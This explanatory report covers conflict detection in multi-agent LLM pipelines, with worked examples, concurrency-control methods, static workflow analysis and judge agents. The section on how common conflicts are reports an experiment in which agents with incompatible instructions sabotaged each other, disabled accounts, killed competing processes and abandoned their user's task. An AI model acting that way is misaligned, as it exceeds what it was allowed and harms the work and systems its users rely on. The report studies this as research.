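# Conflict detection before execution and judge agents after execution in multi-agent LLM pipelines

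## What is a conflict between AI agents, and when does it do harm?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a task by calling tools. A tool call is a request to ordinary software, for example to read a file, search a database, update a customer record or restart a server. The result goes back to the model, which chooses the next call, and this loop continues until the agent finishes or gives up. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* similarly defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Several agents working together make a multi-agent system.

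Agents that work on the same job form a pipeline. They may work in sequence, as when one agent drafts a contract and the next reviews it, or in parallel. In the "agent teams" pattern described in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns*, a coordinator starts several workers as independent processes, and each takes tasks from a shared queue. Parallel work can save time, but two agents can then read and change the same things at once without knowing about each other.

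The agents' shared state is the files, records, memories and live systems that more than one agent can read or change. An action commits when its effect becomes visible to other agents or to the outside world. In a database, the commit is a formal step, and a program can usually withdraw its changes before then. Agents often can't, because a command to a running server, a payment or an e-mail commits as soon as the tool executes it.

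A conflict is a combination of actions by different agents that leaves shared state invalid, even though each action may look right on its own. Engineers have two main ways to deal with conflicts. A pre-execution check tests a proposed action, for instance against what other agents plan to do, and can stop it before it commits. A judge agent is a separate language model that evaluates other agents' work. If it evaluates an action after the commit, its judgment is post-hoc, and any conflict it finds has already left shared state invalid.

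### Three kinds of conflict

*Semantic Consensus* (Acharya, 2026) proposes a way to catch conflicts between agents before execution and sorts them into three kinds. The simplest is contradictory intent, where one agent approves a loan application and another rejects it. If the two agents write to different fields of the record, the database accepts both entries and reports no error.

Resource contention arises when agents together demand more of a resource than is available. Suppose a warehouse holds 60 units, and one agent allocates 50 of them while another allocates 40. Either allocation fits the stock on its own, but together they exceed it by 30 units.

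In a causal violation, one agent's action removes a condition that another agent's action depends on. For example, one agent cancels an order while another ships it. Either action would be acceptable on its own, but a cancelled order must not be shipped.

The kinds of conflict can overlap. Acharya also illustrates causal violation with an agent that schedules a shipment based on stock another agent has already committed elsewhere, which could just as well count as resource contention. The distinction matters more for detection, because each kind requires a different check. Simple arithmetic is enough to detect the warehouse conflict. Detecting the loan conflict requires a rule that "approve" and "reject" exclude each other, and detecting the shipping conflict requires rules about which steps may follow which.

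Acharya's formal definition covers all three. Applying both agents' action sequences to a starting state S₀ gives a new state S′. The agents are in conflict if their actions contradict each other, if the organisation's process can never legitimately reach S′, or if S′ breaks a policy. Someone must therefore have defined what a valid state is. Otherwise, a check has nothing to compare S′ against, and what counts as a conflict is a matter of opinion.

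Two agents can be in conflict under this definition without touching the same record. In Acharya's main example, a customer-support agent settles a complaint with a refund while a compliance agent puts a hold on the same customer's account. The agents use different tools and write to different places, but the company ends up with a refund on a frozen account, which a person then has to sort out. Agents can also touch the same data without conflict. For example, one agent might add a line to a log file that another agent has already read, when nothing in the second agent's plan depends on that line.

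### A conflict on a live system, second by second

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a conflict between two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes is software that runs applications across a group of machines. Each service has a deployment, an entry that specifies how many copies of the service should run and which image (the packaged software) they use.

A faulty rollout had left an unknown number of deployments on a bad image, and agent A had to find them all and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a canary release of a service named geo, meaning a trial version that takes a small share of live traffic so that any fault reaches few users. It had to read geo's current image and create a new deployment, geo-canary, with the same image and no running copies until the next release window.

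At the start, geo has the bad image. A lists the deployments in the cluster and finds three that need repair: geo, profile and reservation. At 4.5 seconds B reads geo's image and gets the bad one, which is still current. At 6.1 seconds B creates geo-canary with that image. A's list is now out of date because it lacks this fourth deployment with the bad image. At 8.2 seconds A repairs the three deployments on its list. From then on B holds a stale read, a value that an agent still relies on after another agent has changed it. Both agents report success, but geo-canary still has the bad image.

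This could not have happened if the agents had worked one after the other. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A's search would have found the canary as a fourth faulty deployment. Database researchers use this comparison as their standard of correctness, called serializability. A concurrent run is correct if its outcome equals that of some serial order of the same participants. The canary run fails this test because no serial order is consistent with its trace. B read geo's image before A changed it, so B must come before A in any equivalent order, but A listed the cluster before B added to it, so A must also come before B.

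Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither agent reasoned badly and that a stronger model would have acted the same way. This is convincing for the reads and writes up to 8.2 seconds, but less so for what followed. When agent A made a closing check of the cluster, the new canary appeared in the listing. Agent A set it aside as outside the incident, but a more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image.

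The conflict had not yet done any harm. The canary had no running copies, so it served no users, and a single command would have put it on the right image. The harm would come when the release window opened and live traffic reached software that everyone believed A had removed. The danger of an invalid state therefore depends on what happens between the commit and the discovery. The canary left time to fix the error, though nobody knew there was one. A payment or an e-mail to a customer leaves no such time, because the commit itself does the harm. Lyu and colleagues, who also tested a repair protocol on the canary case, class both as actions that no later step can reverse.

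### Where a check can stand

A check can stand at five points in the life of a pipeline, and the information available differs at each.

| Point | What a check has to go on | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the workflow | Rules about who may do what; no actions exist yet | Agents take turns, or each has its own files |
| Proposal of an action | The intended action and other agents' declared plans | Comparison of plans |
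| Commit | The actual write and the current state | Locks, version checks, merge tools |
| After each step | The changed state and the agent's report | Tests, or a judge agent |
| After the whole run | The complete record and the final state | A judge agent or a human reviewer |

A common design rule gives every agent its own objects to write, so that no two agents change the same thing. Lyu and colleagues point out that A and B already followed this rule in the canary case, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one. The conflict came from what the agents read. A stricter design, in which agents take turns, would have prevented the conflict but taken longer. In a replay of the case, the two agents needed 50.2 seconds when run one after the other and 31.8 seconds when run in parallel.

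A check at the proposal stage could have caught the conflict just before 6.1 seconds, because by then A intended to replace geo's image and B intended to copy it. The check would have worked only if both agents had declared their plans in enough detail to name the image.

The outcome at the commit is harder to predict, because it depends on how the system's designers define what an agent has read. A commit guard is a pre-execution check that runs as part of the write and typically checks whether the values behind the write still hold. When B created the canary, geo was still on the bad image, so B's reading was current and the write would have passed. When A made its repairs, the three deployments on its list were still faulty, so a guard that checked only those three would also have allowed A's writes. A guard that repeated A's whole listing would have found a deployment that had not been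 there before.

The evidence was visible after the step, but A looked at it and continued. A judge agent that could see both tasks might have caught the conflict. A reviewer at the end of the run might also have caught it, and still in time if the review came before the release window. For the refund on the frozen account, the same review would find the mistake only after the money had been sent.

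### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how accurate a check is. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real conflicts that raise an alarm. Suppose agents propose 100 actions, 10 of which would cause a conflict, and a check raises 16 alarms, 8 of them for real conflicts. Its precision is 8 out of 16, or 50%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The check raises false alarms on 8 safe actions and misses 2 conflicts.

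Neither recall nor precision means much without the other. A check that raised an alarm on all 100 actions would have 100% recall but only 10% precision, and it would stop all work.

Precision also depends on how common conflicts are. If the same check examines 1,000 actions that include 10 conflicts, it still catches 8. But it raises a false alarm on 8 of every 90 safe actions, so the 990 safe actions produce 88 false alarms. Precision drops from 50% to about 8%. Precision measured on a test full of conflicts is therefore a poor guide to precision in a workplace where they are rare.

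### How common conflicts are

To explain what conflicts between AI agents are and when they do harm, papers most often cite the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from execution traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did, in seven multi-agent frameworks. The latest version, from October 2025, covers 1,642 traces and sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: system design (44.2% of failures), misalignment between agents (32.3%) and faulty verification of the work (23.5%).

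These shares are percentages of all failure labels, and one run can carry several labels, so they do not show that agents got in each other's way in a third of all runs. The largest mode in the middle group, at 13.2% of all labels, is the mismatch between reasoning and action, in which an agent states one plan and carries out another. This can happen with a single agent, so the group's share does not measure conflicts over shared state. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied the taxonomy to 310 runs of an agent that investigates computer outages. They found the mismatch in 94% of the runs with one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and in 31% with another, Gemini-3-Flash.

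Older MAST figures are still in circulation. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the share for misalignment between agents at 36.94%, based on a little over 200 traces, and Acharya attributes that figure to the larger collection of more than 1,600. The sample is also limited to systems whose agents share a workspace and an orchestrator, the component that hands out the work, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. Those systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but they ran on models of the GPT-4o generation, which much stronger ones have since replaced. MAST does support Cemri and colleagues' more modest point that a system should not rely on a check at the final stage alone.

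Conflicts can be counted more directly in software repositories. Coding agents submit their work as pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared code base, and the version-control program git reports a conflict when the text of two sets of changes collides. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, replayed merges between pairs of agent-written requests that had been open at the same time in the same repository. Conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs (19.8%) when both requests came from the same agent product, and in 48 of 115 pairs (41.7%) when they came from different products. The second rate applies to few projects, since only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs involved different products. Some pairs may have been rival attempts at one task that nobody meant to combine, which would inflate both rates.

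Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, instead measured how often an agent's pull request conflicts with the main version of the code, and found conflicts in 27.67% of 107,026 pull requests. They looked only at pull requests that were still open or that the project had closed without merging. That filter removed about 790,000 of the 932,791 pull requests in their source, so the rate does not apply to agents' work as a whole.

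A conflict that git reports is fairly harmless. Git stops the merge before anything is committed, and somebody has to spend time reconciling the two versions. Xu and colleagues describe two deeper layers of conflict that git does not detect. In a build conflict, one agent changes a function to require an extra input while another agent adds a call in the old form. The texts merge cleanly, but the program does not compile. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but does the wrong thing. The percentages that Xu and colleagues report leave out both layers.

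*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the deeper layers. It contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same code. The features are compatible but involve overlapping or interdependent code. The agents work on separate machines and can send each other messages. The experimenters then merge the two results, with some automatic help for trivial clashes, and run the tests for both features. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages between the agents substantially reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. Agents can evidently avoid editing the same lines and still produce code that does not work together. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

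Lyu and colleagues report that uncoordinated agents reached a valid result in only 13% of trials. They built each of their ten pairs of tasks to provoke a conflict, so this figure shows the effect of conflicts rather than their frequency.

A low conflict rate can be a sign that agents are hardly working together. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), groups of agents worked together on a computer game for 12 hours. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two earlier versions of Claude, opened hundreds of pull requests that often conflicted, and then abandoned them. Agents based on the later Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their work.

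In another of these experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. This is an extreme case of resource contention, in which the requests themselves used up the system's capacity.

The most severe conflicts came from incompatible instructions. The researchers gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language. No copy knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. Copies of every model tested soon interpreted the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing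 processes.

The outcome depended on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or did not settle within the four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force and then restored the others' access. In many of the peaceful endings, the agents removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers dropped the task their user had given them.

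This is a clear case of contradictory intent. In the canary case, the agents can run one after the other in either order with a good result, so a check only needs to delay one of them. The three incompatible migrations have no good order, because whichever agent goes last undoes the work of the others. A check could have spotted the contradiction by comparing the three instructions before any agent touched the server, but it could not have resolved it, because someone with authority over all three tasks has to choose the language.

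## How can a conflict be detected before an action takes effect?

Locking, optimistic concurrency control and commit predicates detect conflicts before an action takes effect by comparing the proposed action with the data in shared state. Other methods compare one agent's declared plan with another's, or examine the workflow before any agent runs.

In the earlier warehouse example, agent A wants to allocate 50 of the 60 units and agent B wants 40. Suppose one database record stores the stock figure. With no check, both agents read 60. A subtracts 50 and writes 10. B then subtracts 40 from the 60 it read earlier and writes 20. The record now shows 20 units in stock, although the agents have promised 90 units out of 60. Database engineers call this a lost update, because B's write has erased A's.

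Ordinary programs run the same risk, but usually only for a few milliseconds. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a language model reasons for seconds or minutes between reading a value and acting on it. Other agents can change the value several times in that interval.

### Locking

A lock reserves a record for one agent. Agent A locks the stock record, reads 60, works out its allocation, writes 10 and releases the lock. Agent B asks for the lock in the meantime and has to wait. When B gets the lock, it reads 10 and can see that the stock no longer covers 40 units.

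In the PostgreSQL database, a program can lock a row by adding FOR UPDATE to its query. Other transactions (groups of reads and writes that the database treats as a unit) then cannot lock, change or delete the row until the first transaction ends. They can still read it, so if B reads 60 without requesting the lock, its write will wait for A to finish and then overwrite A's update. Every agent therefore has to take the lock before it reads.

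A task that involves several records also needs two-phase locking, which requires a transaction to acquire all its locks before it releases any. If every transaction follows this rule, the outcome is the same as if they had run one after another. Agents can still deadlock. If A holds the stock record and waits for the customer record, while B holds the customer record and waits for the stock record, neither can continue until the system cancels one of the two transactions.

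Locking requires knowing in advance which records an agent will touch, which is hard when the agent chooses each tool call based on the last result. Locking everything it might need is safe but keeps other agents waiting. Yang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for code, where a system can lock whole files or single functions. Smaller locks allow more parallel work but require more bookkeeping.

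Most locks are also unnecessary. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) gives the example of two processes that each pick one of n objects at random. They pick the same object about once in every n transactions, so with 1,000 objects, about 999 of every 1,000 locks would prevent no conflict. Kung and Robinson also objected that a popular object stays locked while the process holding the lock waits for a slow disk. An agent would hold the lock while its model finishes reasoning, which takes far longer than waiting for a disk.

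A lock guarantees that an agent works with current data, but it doesn't check what the agent does with the data. B could read 10 and still allocate 40 units. If one agent approves a loan and releases the lock, the next agent can lock the record and reject the loan. Locking therefore prevents resource contention and causal violations only if the agents act sensibly on what they read, and it can't express that "approve" and "reject" exclude each other.

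### Optimistic concurrency control

Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work at the same time and checks for collisions just before their changes take effect. Kung and Robinson divided each transaction into three phases. In the read phase, the transaction can read freely but changes only private copies, while the system records which objects the transaction has read (the read set) and which it has changed (the write set). In the validation phase, the system checks for collisions. If the transaction passes, the write phase makes the private copies public. If it fails, the system discards the copies and restarts the transaction.

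Each transaction receives a number at the end of its read phase. The outcome must be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in the order of their numbers. To guarantee this, Kung and Robinson require at least one of three conditions to hold for every transaction Tⱼ and every transaction Tᵢ with a lower number:

- Tᵢ finished writing before Tⱼ started reading.
- Tᵢ wrote nothing that Tⱼ read, and Tᵢ finished writing before Tⱼ started writing.
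- Tᵢ wrote nothing that Tⱼ read or wrote, and Tᵢ finished reading before Tⱼ finished reading.

Their simplest implementation allows only one transaction at a time to validate and write. A transaction Tⱼ passes validation only if no transaction that committed after Tⱼ started has written something that Tⱼ read. In set notation, W(Tᵢ) ∩ R(Tⱼ) = ∅ for every such transaction Tᵢ, where W(Tᵢ) is the set of objects Tᵢ wrote and R(Tⱼ) is the set of objects Tⱼ read.

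Suppose both warehouse agents start when the latest transaction number is 17. A finishes first. No other transaction has committed since A started, so A passes validation, writes a stock of 10 and becomes transaction 18. When B tries to commit, the system finds that transaction 18 wrote the stock record, which B had read. B fails validation, loses its private copy with the value 20, and starts again from a stock of 10.

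This method works without advance knowledge of which records an agent will access, but it requires a complete account of what the agent has read. *S-Bus* (2026) describes software that sits between agents and their shared text and reconstructs each agent's read set automatically. The software's guarantees cover only the reads it can observe.

Searches are harder to record than single values. In the canary case, a read set limited to the three deployments on agent A's list would have missed the fourth. Kung and Robinson's design avoids this gap because transactions reach every object by following pointers from other objects. Adding an object changes a pointer, and any transaction that has searched that part of the database has already read the object containing that pointer.

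Many systems use a simpler test based on version numbers. The stock record carries version 17, each change raises the number by one, and B's write succeeds only if the version is still 17. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, recommend that the software running the agent store the version number, instead of leaving this to the agent. A language model may copy the number wrongly, and if the record has since advanced to that wrong number, an outdated write goes through.

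Agents cause problems for optimistic concurrency control that Kung and Robinson treated as rare. To validate a transaction, the system needs the write sets of all transactions that committed during its read phase. Kung and Robinson proposed keeping only a limited number of these sets and failing any transaction old enough to need one that had been discarded. An agent that reasons for ten minutes alongside faster programs could therefore fail without a real conflict. Its long read phase also makes a real conflict more likely. If a transaction fails repeatedly, they propose letting it run while all other writes wait, which amounts to locking the whole database.

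A restart also takes more computation, since the agent has to repeat its reasoning. Lyu and colleagues reject both blocking and aborting for this reason, and their protocol repairs the affected work instead. The method also depends on private copies. A payment or an e-mail has no private copy, so validation protects against a mistaken payment only if the system holds the payment back until the test is over.

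### Commit predicates

A version check detects that a record has changed but not whether the change matters. If a colleague corrects a typo in the product description, the version goes up to 18 and B has to start again, even though there is still enough stock.

A commit predicate avoids unnecessary retries by stating the condition that makes an action safe. Agent A's request becomes "subtract 50 from the stock if the stock is at least 50", and B's becomes "subtract 40 if the stock is at least 40". The database checks the condition and changes the record in one indivisible step. If the stock is 60 and A goes first, 10 units remain and the database rejects B's request. If the agents had requested only 10 and 20 units, both requests would have succeeded in either order, whereas a version check would have made one agent start over.

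Zheng and colleagues compared three such guards, using an agent that wants to promote a snapshot, that is, to make a saved copy of some data the official one. The agent has seen that the snapshot passed its validation tests and has version 17. The guards respond differently to changes that happen before the agent commits:

| Change before the commit | Guard against any change in the system | Version guard | Predicate guard |
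|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation; its version rises to 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit counter in the snapshot's record changes; its version rises to 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere; the snapshot stays at version 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe, so the predicate guard gives the right answer in all three cases.

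This approach requires someone to write the safety condition for each kind of action in advance. Zheng and colleagues did so for sixteen operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a user access. Each condition requires that the operation makes sense in the current state, that policy allows it, that the data are intact and that nobody has already carried it out. The last requirement matters when an agent receives no reply to a successful request and sends it again. In the warehouse, it would stop A from allocating the same 50 units twice.

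Commit predicates can express all three kinds of conflict if the relevant facts are in one record. "Ship only if the order is not cancelled" prevents a causal violation, and "approve only if the loan is still undecided" prevents contradictory decisions. Zheng and colleagues note that a conditional write can check the row it modifies, but a condition that depends on other rows or outside services requires coordination with whoever changes those. For example, a refund might require that the customer's account has no hold. Unless the refund also locks the account, a hold could be placed after the database checks the account but before it records the refund.

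A predicate also relies on the stored data being correct, but agents that share a memory may disagree about the facts. For example, B may report a stock of 45 when the memory holds A's figure of 60. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) proposes settling such contradictions with a fixed formula. The software locks the entry only while it compares the two claims and saves the result. Each claim's score, between 0 and 1, is the average of three numbers for how recent the claim is, how strong its evidence is, and how often the agent has been right on that subject. The agent's stated confidence doesn't affect the score.

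Evidence from a tool, such as a sensor reading, is worth up to 0.85, while an agent's bare assertion is worth 0.30. If the claims are otherwise equal, their scores differ by a third of 0.55, or about 0.18, and the claim backed by the sensor reading wins. Evidence from a database record is worth up to 0.90, so a claim backed by one would outscore the sensor-backed claim by less than 0.02. This difference is below the threshold of 0.05, so the software keeps both claims and marks the newer one as pending.

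This caution leaves many disputes open. In a test with 495 questions, the software reached a decision on only 21% of them, compared with 89% when the latest write always won. It replaced or rejected a correct answer in 3.9% of its decisions, compared with 12.2% under the latest-write rule.

### A formally verified detector

Locks, validation and predicates all guard against data that change while an agent is working. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives this failure an exact definition and proves that a program detects it. In Khan's model, each operation by an agent has a read phase, a generation phase in which the language model works out what to do, and a write phase. Operation i suffers from "stale generation" if another agent's operation j writes to something that i has read, and two conditions hold:

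- read time of i < write time of j < write time of i
- the value that i read ≠ the value that j wrote

In the unprotected warehouse, B reads 60 at time 0, A writes 10 at time 1 and B writes at time 2. Since 0 < 1 < 2 and 60 ≠ 10, B's operation fits the definition. Khan points out that giving each agent a consistent snapshot of the data doesn't solve the problem. The 60 was correct when B read it and became wrong while B was reasoning.

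Khan defines three more anomalies. In a phantom-tool anomaly, an agent chooses a tool that disappears before the agent can use it. In a causal cascade, an agent's action stands even though the system has withdrawn an earlier action it was based on. In tool-effect reordering, the system carries out an agent's writes in a different order than the agent intended.

For each anomaly, Khan wrote a detector in Rust and used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, to prove it sound and complete. Soundness means that every alarm matches the anomaly's formal definition, and completeness means that every match in the log raises an alarm. The guarantee is weaker for causal cascades, because ordinary logs don't show which actions the system has withdrawn. The detector for cascades looks for values that no logged write can explain. This catches cascades, but it also raises an alarm when an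 agent reads a starting value that nobody logged.

Verus checked 274 proof obligations across the project. The proofs assume, without proof, that Verus, its standard library, and the standard Rust lock that keeps parallel parts of a program from interfering with each other all work correctly. They also rely on two assumptions about how the proofs represent text and missing values.

The detectors read logs of completed operations, so they can't stop anything by themselves. Khan therefore also built systems that prevent stale generation. One uses locks, and another validates an agent's reads at commit, using a verified function to decide whether a write may go ahead. A third version skips this validation when an operation writes nothing to shared state, and its proof holds only if every operation writes something. In that version, an agent that only reads a value and reports it could still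 pass on outdated information.

Khan tested the detectors on 700 synthetic logs and 300 sessions with GPT-4o. Stale generation occurred in 1% of sessions where agents carried out a plan, 35% where they sorted incoming cases, and 100% where they edited and reviewed a text. Khan had designed the first and last tasks to produce such extremes, so the rates don't show how common the problem is in practice. Khan also reproduced a related failure, a lost update, in a real agent application, ByteDance's deer-flow, using the project's own test.

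Even a detector proven perfect by its formal definition can raise alarms about changes that wouldn't affect an agent's decision. Khan measured how often an agent would have decided differently if it had seen the new value. This ranged from 0% for an agent that produced its content independently of the value to 100% for one whose job was to assess it.

### Comparison of declared intentions

Checks on data can miss a conflict like the refund on a frozen account. The support agent writes to a complaint ticket and a payment system, while the compliance agent writes to the customer's account, so each can lock its own records without blocking the other. If the support agent never read the account, the compliance agent's write doesn't overlap with its read set, and validation succeeds. A predicate on the ticket is also true. The actions conflict because of a company rule that links the records,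 and a check on the records alone won't detect this unless someone has built the rule into it.

Acharya's Semantic Consensus Framework tries to find such contradictions by comparing what agents intend to do. It intercepts each action before it runs and registers it in a graph as an "intent node". The node records:

- the agent and its role
- the intended action, in a vocabulary that all agents share
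- the business entities involved, such as an order or an account, and the state the agent expects them to be in
- the state in which the action should leave them
- the agent's confidence
- any actions by other agents on which this one depends

The software then draws arrows between nodes whose actions may affect each other. A "dependency" arrow means one action needs the result of another. A "potential-conflict" arrow joins actions that may leave the same entity in incompatible states. A "causal-chain" arrow means one action may change a condition that another relies on.

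Each type of conflict has its own rule. The software reports contradictory intent if two nodes share an entity and their intended end states exclude each other. It reports resource contention if two actions rely on the same condition and either would destroy it. It reports a causal violation if one action depends on a state that another will change and nothing determines which goes first.

In the warehouse, A and B both declare that they need enough free stock. A's allocation would leave 10 units, too few for B, and B's would leave 20, too few for A, so the software can report resource contention before either agent writes anything. But the result depends on how the agents state their conditions. If both declared that they expect exactly 60 units, the same rule would raise an alarm even if each wanted only 5.

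The rules also require a model of the business. Companies can supply it as workflow diagrams, lists of permitted states or policy documents. The model specifies which states exclude each other, which steps must come first and who may decide what. It also lists synonyms, so the software doesn't treat "approve" and "approved" as different outcomes.

With such a model, the framework can catch the refund on the frozen account. If both agents name the customer's account as an entity, and the model defines a refund and a hold as mutually exclusive, the software reports contradictory intent. If the support agent names only the ticket, the two nodes share no entity, so that rule doesn't apply. The causal rule could still detect the conflict, but only if the support agent had declared that the refund requires an account in good standing. The method can detect conflicts across records, but only when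 the agents' declarations and the company's model include the necessary information.

When the framework finds a conflict, it tries to settle it in a fixed order:

1. Company policy decides if it gives a clear answer, for example that compliance takes priority over customer convenience.
2. Otherwise, the agent with more authority prevails. This depends on its role, its relevant skills and its past accuracy.
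3. If that doesn't settle the matter, the agent that registered its intent first goes ahead, and the framework reconsiders the other's intent afterwards.
4. If the conflict is still unresolved, a human receives a report and decides.

If A and B have equal authority, A gets its 50 units because it registered first, and the framework then finds that B's 40 are no longer available. This is a reasonable way to share out stock but not to decide a loan, because the order of registration is unrelated to whether the applicant can repay. One agent has almost always registered before the other, so the third rule leaves few cases for a human to decide.

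Comparing every pair among n intents takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so the number grows roughly with the square of n. It is 45 for 10 intents, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. Acharya tested the framework in 600 simulated runs with four to six agents each and suggests dividing the graph by business area for larger systems. This reduces the number of comparisons but could separate departments whose actions conflict, such as support and compliance.

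In the simulation, no language model had to put its plans into this form. Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff (2026), in *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*, tested that step in a small factory example. A scheduling agent announced in plain English that it would run a batch from 14:00 to 16:00 at about 92% of peak electrical load. An energy agent stated a goal of keeping the total load below 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. Claude Opus 4.8 translated both statements into a fixed format, and ordinary software compared the times and percentages. The software calculated that the batch would exceed the limit by 12 percentage points and suggested running it after 17:00.

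This division of labour makes the comparison repeatable, but an error in the translation would still lead to a wrong result. Markaj and colleagues plan to let an operator confirm that the software has interpreted each goal correctly. Their system only gives advice, so a person or the agent responsible has to accept its suggestion before anything changes. They have tried it on this one conflict, with a simulated factory.

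### Static analysis of the workflow

Some conflicts are visible in a workflow's design before any agent starts. Many developers define a workflow as a graph whose nodes are steps, such as calls to an agent or a tool, and whose edges show which step can follow which. Static analysis examines this graph without running the workflow.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from workflows written in four common agent frameworks. It makes six structural checks. For instance, it looks for steps that lead nowhere and can test whether every route to a sensitive tool passes through human approval. It can also check rules about the order of events, such as a rule that a human must review the case between a hold on an account and a refund. The tool turns this rule into a small state machine that switches to "review needed" after a hold and back after a review.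 It then follows every route through the graph while tracking this state, and reports any route on which a refund occurs while a review is still needed.

Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% lacked a required human approval step. The researchers wrote these workflows themselves and chose them to test the tool, so the percentages don't show how common such defects are. The tool is also of limited use for conflicts between parallel agents, because it defines a run as a single path through the graph. If the hold is on one parallel branch and the refund is on another, no single path contains both, so the tool can't detect a violation of the rule about their order.

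*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents APSIS, a tool that looks directly for conflicts between parallel steps. APSIS records which steps read and write each piece of shared state and how the framework combines simultaneous writes. It treats two steps as concurrent if no path leads from either to the other. It reports a "racing write" if two concurrent steps write to the same place and the framework keeps only the last value. It reports a "stale read" if one step reads what another writes and no path ensures that the write comes first.

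In the warehouse, the workflow might start A and B in parallel and let both overwrite the stock figure. APSIS could report the racing write without knowing that the stock is 60 or how many units each agent requests. The developer could then place one agent after the other or define a rule for combining their changes. Placing B after A would prevent the lost update, but static analysis can't determine whether requests for 50 and 40 units will exceed the stock on a given day.

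Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 workflows with known bugs of many kinds, and on the corrected versions. The tool had 91% precision and 84% recall overall, and 93% and 81% for bugs involving shared state. Without information about how steps behave, including how frameworks combine writes, recall for shared-state bugs fell to 31%. Three language models given the same workflows found 77% to 88% of the bugs, but they also flagged 49% to 67% of the corrected versions, compared with 8% for APSIS.

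Half of the workflows in this test had a bug, and precision would be lower where bugs are rarer. If only 50 out of 1,000 workflows had one, the same error rates would give 42 correct alarms and 76 false ones, a precision of about 36%. Precision in practice might be higher than that, since a corrected version closely resembles its faulty original and is probably harder to judge than an average workflow. A false alarm at this stage wastes only a developer's time, because no agent is waiting.

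APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in published projects, and the developers have fixed 33. One was in an example from NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit. Several parallel steps summarised parts of a document collection and wrote their results to the same list, but nothing specified how to combine them. When two steps finished together, the program either lost a summary or crashed. The workflow had passed the framework's checks, and the fault appeared only with batches large enough to produce simultaneous writes.

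Static analysis needs a graph that exists before the run. Chen and colleagues' analysis can handle a model's choice between known next steps by treating each one as possible. But an agent that freely decides which files to open and which commands to run has no such graph, and the agents in the canary case didn't have one either. Some frameworks also let agents add new agents or change the workflow's rules during the run. Xavier and colleagues warn that the earlier guarantees may then no longer hold, and that the tool has to check the new graph.

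## How does a judge agent check finished work, and how often is it right?

In recent tests, post-hoc judges, which evaluate work after it has taken effect, agreed with human reviewers on about 76% to 94% of verdicts. These agreement rates don't distinguish between types of error. Some judges miss many faults, and others raise false alarms on a third of good runs. A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it can read.

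### How a judge works

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used judges to check agents that carry out tasks on live websites. For the final evaluation, the judge received the task, the list of the agent's actions and the text of the last web page, and had to give a short explanation and a "YES" or "NO" answer. In one run, the agent had to find the deals at an amusement park called Great Escape. The judge answered "NO" because the agent's actions included several failed attempts to select the park from a menu and the browser was still on the home page.

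Other judges receive more or less than this. In the earlier case of the refund on a frozen account, a judge's chances of finding the conflict would depend on its evidence:

| What the judge reads | What it can find out |
|---|---|
| The support agent's final reply | The agent reports a refund |
| The support agent's trace | Which checks the agent made first; the hold appears only if the agent looked at the account |
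| Both agents' traces | One agent issued a refund and the other placed a hold, and in which order |
| The final state of the records | The same account now has both a refund and a hold |

*Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a system for training agents that operate computers. Software compares the database row by row before and after a run, and one of the system's judges uses the differences to decide whether the agent made only the intended change. If several agents wrote to the database at once, the differences would include all their changes, and the judge would need to know every agent's task.

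Many judges also receive a rubric, a list of criteria for the verdict. Developers can write the rubric in advance, or a model can write one for each task, as another judge in *Fara-1.5* does.

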